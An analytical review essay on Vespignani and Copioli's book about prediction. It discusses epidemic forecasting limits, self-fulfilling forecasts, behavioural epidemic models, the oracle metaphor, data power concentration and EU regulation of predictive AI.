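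Forecasts in Vespignani's sense reach one to four weeks ahead, become less reliable with each week, and need constant revision. The modellers at FBK, an Italian research foundation that advised the government during the pandemic, put the limit for Covid-19 at two or three weeks (FBK, 2022). Stefano Merler, who leads the group, said at a round table with Vespignani that one reason for such limits is that people's behaviour changes all the time, partly because of political decisions (FBK, *Modelli predittivi e scenari pandemici*, 2020).

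Distinguishing scenarios from forecasts answers the charge that the CDC made a false forecast. But a scenario is harder to test. If its conditions don't occur, its author can always blame that for the difference between the scenario and the outcome, so nobody should rely on a modeller's scenarios without independent evidence, such as accurate short-term forecasts. Calling the figure a scenario also doesn't stop people from reacting to it, since a newspaper reader who sees "1.4 million" may be just as frightened.

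The distinction also narrows the book's claims considerably. A limit of four weeks falls far short of the proposal's "future without secrets". When Capocci (2022), in *Vespignani: «La pandemia non ha una data di scadenza»*, asked whether a later variant might be more dangerous, Vespignani replied that nobody could predict which direction the virus would take. He added that serious forecasts are based on data, which did not exist yet. He still makes the comparison with meteorology, but at the hearing he used it mainly to argue for national centres that would combine several models and issue one consistent bulletin.

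### Sales forecasts and false rankings

The third chapter's playful forecast of the book's own sales could help to bring itself about. A publisher who expects large sales will print more copies and spend more on advertising, and bookshops will display the book more prominently. A forecast of poor sales could do the opposite. The chapter also covers predictions of how successful a scientist's or an artist's career will be, where the effect could be more serious. If funders give grants to the scientists with the best forecasts, the grants will help those scientists' careers, and the algorithm will look more accurate than it was.

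Measuring how strong such effects are requires giving people false information and observing how they respond. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, who later led the Fragile Families Challenge, and Duncan Watts did this in an experiment published in 2008. On their website, 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands, see how often others had downloaded each song, and download the ones they liked. For some participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular.

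For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted ranking did not come true for the market as a whole. Participants who saw false rankings also downloaded fewer songs overall. A download count describes the present rather than the future, so the experiment is only an analogy for a sales forecast. Still, it suggests that a forecast can noticeably raise or lower a book's sales but cannot make just any book a bestseller, and that quality limits the effect.

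### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

If forecasters know how people will react, they can allow for it. Suppose that an epidemic will cause 1,000 cases if nobody reacts, and that people prevent one case for every two in the published forecast. If F is the published forecast, the number of cases will be

R(F) = 1,000 − F/2.

If a forecaster announces 1,000 cases, there will be 500. Revising the forecast to 500 leads to 750 cases. But a forecast of 667 leads to 1,000 − 333 = 667 cases, so it comes true even though people have reacted to it. This number is the solution to F = 1,000 − F/2, which is F = 1,000/1.5.

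Two papers from 1954 showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. One was by Herbert Simon, on election polls, and the other was by two of his colleagues, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. The quantity being forecast must have a limited range, such as 0 to 100 percent of the vote, and the outcome must change without jumps as the forecast changes. When the forecast is a single number, the outcome cannot be below a forecast at the bottom of the range or above one at the top. As the forecast moves from bottom to top, the outcome therefore goes from at or above the forecast to at or below it, and without jumps the two must be equal at some point. For several numbers at once, the result follows from a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

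The condition about jumps matters in practice because governments often act on fixed thresholds. A government might, for example, impose a lockdown whenever the forecast is 600 cases or more. If there would be 200 cases with the lockdown and 1,000 without it, every forecast below 600 leads to 1,000 cases and every other forecast leads to 200, so no single number the forecaster could announce would be right.

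The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows how people will react, and nobody has a reliable formula for that. The forecaster could instead use trial and error, publishing a forecast, observing the outcome, and publishing that outcome as the next forecast. In the first example this produces 1,000, 500, 750, 625, 688 and so on, approaching 667, because each revision halves the error and reverses its direction. If people react three times as strongly, the outcome is 1,000 − 1.5F and the correct forecast is 400, but each revision makes the error 1.5 times larger. A forecaster who starts at 410 goes on to 385, 422, 366 and 451, and eventually alternates between 0 and 1,000. If each additional forecast case prevents b cases, this method settles on the correct forecast only when b is less than 1.

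A more cautious forecaster could move the forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome each time. In the second example, that leads from 410 to 397.5 and then to 400.6. The method still works only if the same situation repeats. In a real epidemic, immunity, the weather and the public's patience all change between forecasts.

Even when the correct forecast can be found, it may not be the most useful one. In the first example, the true forecast of 667 cases leaves 667 people ill, while the false forecast of 1,000 leaves only 500. The two promises in the book's subtitle conflict here, because the forecaster can either predict the future accurately or change it more. An official who wants as few cases as possible has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice that the forecasts are always too high and stop listening. The official could instead publish a scenario, truthfully giving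 1,000 as the number of cases to expect if nobody reacts, and let people decide what to do.

### Modelling how people react

*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) takes up part of the task that Vespignani set in 2009. It compares three ways of including people's reactions in an epidemic model. All three models share a standard core, in which people move from susceptible to infected but not yet infectious, then to infectious, then to recovered.

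The first model uses Google's records of how much people moved around. If visits to shops, workplaces and other places fall by half, the model cuts contacts to a quarter, because two people can meet only if both are out. Forecasting with it requires assuming that people will keep moving exactly as they did at the end of the data.

The second model uses no mobility data. It divides susceptible people into ordinary and cautious ones, and cautious people catch the disease at a lower rate. If D is the number of deaths reported the day before, ordinary people become cautious at the rate

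β(1 − e^(−γD)),

where β is the highest possible rate and γ determines how sensitive people are to deaths. With no deaths, nobody becomes cautious. As deaths mount, the rate rises quickly and then levels off at β. Cautious people relax again, and do so faster when there are more healthy, unworried people around them. The third model is cruder: it lowers everybody's risk of infection by an amount that depends on recent and total deaths.

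Gozzi and colleagues tested the models on the first wave of Covid-19 in eight cities, including Bogotá, London and New York, and in the South African province of Gauteng. They fitted each model to weekly deaths up to a certain date, forecast the next four weeks, then moved the date forward a week and repeated the process. They compared the results with a baseline that repeats the latest weekly figure for all four weeks. Their score penalises a forecast for giving too wide a range and for missing the outcome.

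The model with cautious people did best overall. Its median error score was 0.64 times the baseline's, compared with 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the third model, and nearly 70 percent of its forecasts beat the baseline. The mobility model had the best median score in six of the nine places, but its lead over the model with cautious people was statistically clear in only three. The mobility model did worse than the baseline in Bogotá, where people had cut their movements early in response to the global emergency, but cases and deaths rose afterwards.

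A formula for people's caution can, surprisingly, compete with detailed records of what they actually did. This doesn't establish that modelling people's reactions improved the forecasts, because all three models include reactions in some form, and the main comparison has no version of the same model without them. The models also beat two simple growth curves, but the curves differ from the models in many other ways. The tests also used corrected death figures, whereas a forecaster in 2020 had only the first, incomplete reports. Northeastern University's claim that the researchers "have found a solution" to the problem of behaviour therefore goes too far.

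Other work makes it more likely that reactions do matter. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (2022) examined the models that forecast US Covid deaths for the CDC to find which features were associated with accuracy. Allowing infection rates to change as people respond to risk helped most, and a simple model built around this and a few other features was as accurate as the best models examined. This evidence is retrospective, since the analysts already knew which models had done well. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (2026) makes the comparison that Gozzi and colleagues left out, between the standard model, in which contacts stay constant, and three variants in which behaviour changes. It concludes that the standard model gets both the transmissibility of the disease and the final size of the epidemic wrong.

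A more serious difficulty for the book's second promise is that models can agree on the number of deaths but disagree about what is causing them. For Santiago de Chile, Gozzi and colleagues' mobility model estimated that each infected person would initially infect 4.2 others, while the other two models estimated 1.9 and 1.8. An outbreak can slow down because people drastically reduced their contacts with a very contagious virus, or because smaller changes were enough against a less contagious one. The difference may not matter much for a four-week forecast, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to know what will happen if it reopens the schools.

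Researchers are still refining how epidemic models describe behaviour. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital data from four US states to estimate how people weigh the risk of infection against the cost of precautions. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to simulate people's responses. In its forecasts for autumn 2020, the hospital admissions projected for one week influence how much contact the simulated people have in the next.

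In that model, the projected admissions stand in for the admissions people would later hear about, while in Gozzi and colleagues' model, simulated people react to reported deaths. Neither model represents the effect Vespignani described in 2009, in which people change their plans because they read a forecast. This omission is probably harmless for a routine four-week forecast that few members of the public see. It matters most for alarming projections early in an epidemic, like those for Ebola, when the forecast gets the most attention and modellers have the least data on how people will respond.

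## The oracle comparison and the power to predict

According to the 2021 review, Vespignani admits in the printed book, with some self-mockery, to being a modern oracle. In ancient Greece, armies took seers to war and cities consulted them before important decisions. Vespignani and Copioli write that seers became rich and famous this way, and that whoever has access to data and algorithms now has "the same gift".

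Vespignani and Copioli's example is Calchas, the Greek army's seer in Homer's *Iliad*. When a plague strikes the camp, Calchas announces that Apollo sent it because Agamemnon, the commander, is holding a priest's daughter captive, and that it will end only when she goes home. Agamemnon gives her up but takes Achilles's captive in her place, and the Greeks nearly lose the war because of the two men's quarrel. Calchas's explanation of the epidemic changed what the army did, but seers could only influence decisions that other people made. Before speaking, Calchas asks Achilles to protect him from Agamemnon's anger, a detail that Vespignani and Copioli leave out.

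Vespignani thinks that modern forecasters differ from seers in their method. Seers claimed to receive messages from the gods, or to read signs in nature that meant nothing to anyone else. Scientists' power to predict comes from the scientific method, because they work from data and models.

The epigraph to the introduction, from Euripides' *Iphigenia in Aulis*, is less respectful of seers. In the play, Calchas has declared that the fleet will get a fair wind only if Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter. Achilles scoffs that a seer is a man who "with luck tells the truth sometimes, with frequent falsehoods". This fits poorly with the later statement that the Greeks considered seers infallible, but it is a good warning for forecasters, because a few correct predictions prove little unless somebody also counts the wrong ones. Calchas did not need a good record to have his way, since Agamemnon believed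 him and went ahead with the sacrifice.

A forecaster can gain power by being believed or by being right. The book's oracle comparison covers both, and its political examples show how much the two can differ.

### Baidu, Cambridge Analytica and Rousseau

In 2016, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu announced a system for predicting where dangerous crowds will form. They had studied a stampede that killed 36 people in Shanghai on New Year's Eve 2014. People often look up a place on Baidu's maps before they travel there, so a surge in searches for one spot can give one to three hours' warning. The police could use that time to close a metro station, but Vespignani and Copioli point out that the police could also use it to suppress a protest. The warning supposedly comes too late for that, but Vespignani and Copioli doubt that this would deter the authorities. They are probably right,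 since an hour is long enough to seal off a square. A more accurate algorithm would make both uses easier, so the safeguard has to be limits on who receives the forecast and what the law lets them do with it.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, used data from the Facebook accounts of Americans (50 million, according to the proposal) to estimate which party each person favoured and send them targeted messages. Vespignani and Copioli take this as a sign that algorithms can change how politics works. The case is weaker evidence of predictive power than it looks, because Britain's data protection regulator, which examined the company's records, reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy. Yet the company had sold its services to two presidential campaigns, benefiting, like Calchas, from a reputation for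 foresight.

The third example, Rousseau, hardly involves prediction. It was the website on which members of Italy's Five Star Movement voted on candidates and policies, and its power came from running those votes. In 2019 Italy's data protection authority fined the association behind it €50,000 over security failings and warned that administrators could have altered the results. Vespignani and Copioli are more interested in a claim by Davide Casaleggio, who ran the platform, that simple messages can easily condition people, just as they can condition ant colonies.

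The book uses anthills to show that order needs no leader. Casaleggio instead concludes from ants that if collective behaviour follows from simple interactions, anyone who can change those interactions can steer the colony. This is an uncomfortable claim for the book, because nothing in complexity science rules it out. A company can change how people interact even in a society with no leader, and Vespignani and Copioli themselves note that an algorithm selects which posts people see on social networks.

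### Crystal balls and plutonium

According to the 2021 review, Vespignani turns from companies to countries in the epilogue of the printed book. Forecasting takes computing infrastructure and a lot of data, so he expects economic inequality to produce inequality in foresight, with some governments able to predict events and others left guessing. He expects the governments that can predict to keep quiet about it, which will make them hard to regulate.

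Vespignani's own work on Ebola is an example of such a divide. In the proposal, he mentions with some pride that his team used supercomputers to trace the West African outbreak from Boston, "without having to pack our bags". He made his projections public, so officials in Liberia could read them, but they would have struggled to run such a model themselves and use it to answer their own questions.

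The review does not mention that secrecy also keeps a forecast from defeating itself, because people cannot react to what they never hear. Someone who correctly expects a share price to fall, for example, will profit only while other traders expect something else. The oracle comparison fails here, because a seer who tells nobody anything has no influence, while the forecaster Vespignani fears in the epilogue gains power by being right and keeping quiet.

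He then compares data science with nuclear research. National and international agencies supervised the development of nuclear technology. Vespignani considers data and algorithms a scientific revolution of the same magnitude, but private companies control it. They produce both the science and the "plutonium", his term for the data, and they decide who can use that data. The only check he sees at present is publicly funded research, which shows openly what the methods can do, although the companies give researchers only small amounts of data.

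The comparison is slightly too favorable to governments. The proposal celebrates Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942. That reactor was part of the secret American project that built the atomic bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was not founded until 1957. State supervision kept nuclear technology out of private hands, but for years the public had little say in it.

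Vespignani is right about concentration, at least in AI. In *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech*, a dossier for an association of Italian scientists, De Nicola and Carra (2026) report that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, compared with about half in 2015. They put the 2026 infrastructure spending of five American companies at $660 billion to $725 billion, more than three times what the US government spends on civilian research. Universities can rarely afford to repeat the largest experiments, even when the code is public.

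Plutonium is a poor analogy for data, however. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. There is no similar threshold for data, as the failure of Google Flu Trends shows. Data can also be copied easily, so a company that shares them still has them. And people produce new data every day by carrying a phone, and have legal rights over what companies do with them.

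These differences matter because the analogy suggests a policy that Vespignani does not want. Governments try to keep plutonium away from nearly everyone, whereas he complains that companies share too little data. In chapter six, the proposal describes a future in which big data and algorithms are something like a public asset. It cites Global Pulse, a United Nations programme that has used big data to follow the effects of climate change and monitor HIV prevention. Strict controls on who may hold data would hinder such work.

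Advanced computer chips are a closer equivalent of plutonium, because nobody can copy them for free and very few companies can make them. De Nicola and Carra note that Nvidia sells most of the processors used for AI and that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The United States already restricts exports of such chips. For data and research, De Nicola and Carra suggest a different nuclear precedent, CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. They propose a European institution for AI on the same scale. European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of nuclear research, and its convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public.

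Private and public power are also less clearly divided than in the epilogue. Most of the AI weather models were trained on the archive of the European weather centre, a public body. Governments, in turn, buy predictions and surveillance from companies. De Nicola and Carra cite a $30 million contract under which the software company Palantir is building a data platform for US immigration enforcement.

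Academics, journalists and regulators can all act as a check. Academics helped to expose Google's errors, which they could do because the American health authorities published figures to compare with Google's. Journalists uncovered the Cambridge Analytica affair, and data protection authorities investigated both that company and Rousseau.

### Oracles that nobody can check

The education scholar Pietro Corazza (2021), in *L'intelligenza collettiva al tempo delle piattaforme digitali*, gives reason to doubt that scientific method is enough to separate algorithms from oracles. Corazza builds on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who denied that experiments give people direct access to nature. In the seventeenth century Robert Boyle showed that a feather hung still inside a glass vessel from which he had pumped the air. Boyle and the witnesses in his laboratory had to interpret this result, and interpreters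 can be mistaken or have interests of their own. Scientists cope with this by letting others examine their data, repeat their experiments and refute their results.

Digital platforms weaken these checks by keeping their data and algorithms secret. Anderson's "end of theory" makes the checks seem unnecessary, because if data need no interpreter, there is no fallible interpreter to question. Corazza calls the result an oracular idea of knowledge, in which people must accept an answer because they cannot find out how the platform reached it. By this standard, a company that keeps its data secret is an oracle to its customers even if its methods are excellent. Vespignani would probably agree, since he and his co-authors criticised Google for never publishing its flu search terms.

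Corazza also worries that a forecast can make a political question look technical. Predicting which families are likely to abuse a child doesn't settle how much help poor families deserve or when officials should intervene. But Rhema Vaithianathan, who designed a system to make such predictions, hoped everyone would come to regard the information from big data as perfectly apolitical.

Still, platforms need not remain oracles. Corazza points out that some supposed "black boxes" are quite simple, and that their owners call them complex to avoid scrutiny. Even when an algorithm really is complex, the public can ask what its designers wanted it to achieve and which compromises they accepted. Vespignani and Copioli carelessly describe weather models as black boxes, although these models run on well-known equations. They also urge readers to regulate algorithms before "the algorithm gets to regulate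 us", which draws attention away from its owners.

Corazza (2023), in *Algoritmi come oracoli?*, asks educational institutions to use publicly controlled digital infrastructure instead of contracting it out to private companies. Vespignani's book is not in the bibliography of Corazza's 2021 thesis, and the abstract of the 2023 article discusses the oracle metaphor in general, so there is no sign that Corazza was replying to him.

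### Véliz: predictions as commands

The philosopher Carissa Véliz's *Prophecy* (2026) is a book about the ethics of prediction. According to the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI*, Véliz argues that computer scientists now play the part of ancient oracles and that predictions about people tend to fulfil themselves. In an interview, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she explains that predictions sound like descriptions but are often disguised commands. For example, "It's going to rain tomorrow" means "take your umbrella". When a financial agency announces that a country is heading for trouble, investors leave, which brings the trouble about. The interview does not mention Vespignani.

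Véliz also gives a different account of the origins of social statistics. Vespignani and Copioli begin with Quetelet's admiration for mechanics, whereas she stresses the needs of officials, who had neither divine right nor an election to justify their decisions and so turned to numbers. Algorithms now serve a similar purpose, because officials can blame them for decisions.

Véliz gives the example of Britain in 2020, when the pandemic prevented school exams and the government used an algorithm to predict the grades students would have received. In England the algorithm lowered almost 40 percent of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the government gave way after students protested. Because the prediction had replaced the exam, no result could ever show which grades were wrong. Similarly, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another offence, nobody will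 learn whether the defendant would have committed it. Véliz says that such predictions cannot be falsified, and in these cases she has a strong point. It does not apply to forecasts in general, because weather services and forecasting tournaments routinely compare their forecasts with what happened.

Véliz goes too far when she treats success in predicting people as a sign of control. Jailing someone makes their location easy to predict, but most people are also easy to locate at three in the morning, when they are asleep at home and nobody is controlling them. She is right that democracy depends on not knowing who will win the next election, but a forecaster who gives a candidate a 60 percent chance measures that uncertainty without removing it.

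She and Vespignani agree on a good deal. She uses a weather app every day and has no objection to predictions about things, because forecasting rain does not affect the rain. Vespignani makes the same point in his umbrella example. Both regard prediction as a source of power. He wants to regulate that power and use it for the public good, while she wants less prediction of people and more preparation. Epidemics are a difficult case for her position, because a virus is a thing but spreads through what people do, and a hospital cannot prepare sensibly without an estimate of how many patients to expect.

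### Vespignani on AI, and European law

Vespignani has continued to speak about AI since the book. In November 2023 he discussed its challenges and opportunities in an interview with the newspaper *La Stampa* (ISI Foundation, *Intervista a La Stampa di Alessandro Vespignani*, 2023). In May 2026 he told Northeastern Global News (2026) that the impact of AI, like pandemics and climate change, is not a local problem.

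Of the recent publications Northeastern University lists for Vespignani, *Human-AI coevolution* (2025) comes closest to the book's subject. He and 16 co-authors describe a loop in which people's choices become training data for algorithms, whose recommendations then shape people's next choices. A streaming service, for example, suggests films based on what subscribers have watched, then uses what they watch next to update its suggestions. Its predictions may improve partly because it has changed subscribers' tastes. The paper calls for a new field to study such loops. This complicates the book's proposal, which treats digital traces like a telescope, because a telescope does not change what it observes.

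European law now covers some of the dangers in the book's last chapter. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use only a profile or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The police may still use AI to support a human judgement based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Act also bans using biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's political opinions or religion. It bans scoring people on their social behaviour when this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and it bans AI that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm.

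These bans would not clearly stop the book's own examples. Baidu's system forecasts crowds at a place rather than crimes by a person. The Act classes AI intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so its makers must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. De Nicola and Carra report that a package announced in May 2026 proposed two deadlines for the high-risk rules, one in December 2027 and one in 2028. A separate EU regulation on political advertising is more relevant to the Cambridge Analytica case. Since October 2025 it has forbidden advertisers to target people online with profiles built from sensitive data, including their political opinions.

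The EU has also begun to loosen the companies' control over their data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by regulators have been able to use its Digital Services Act to request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets.
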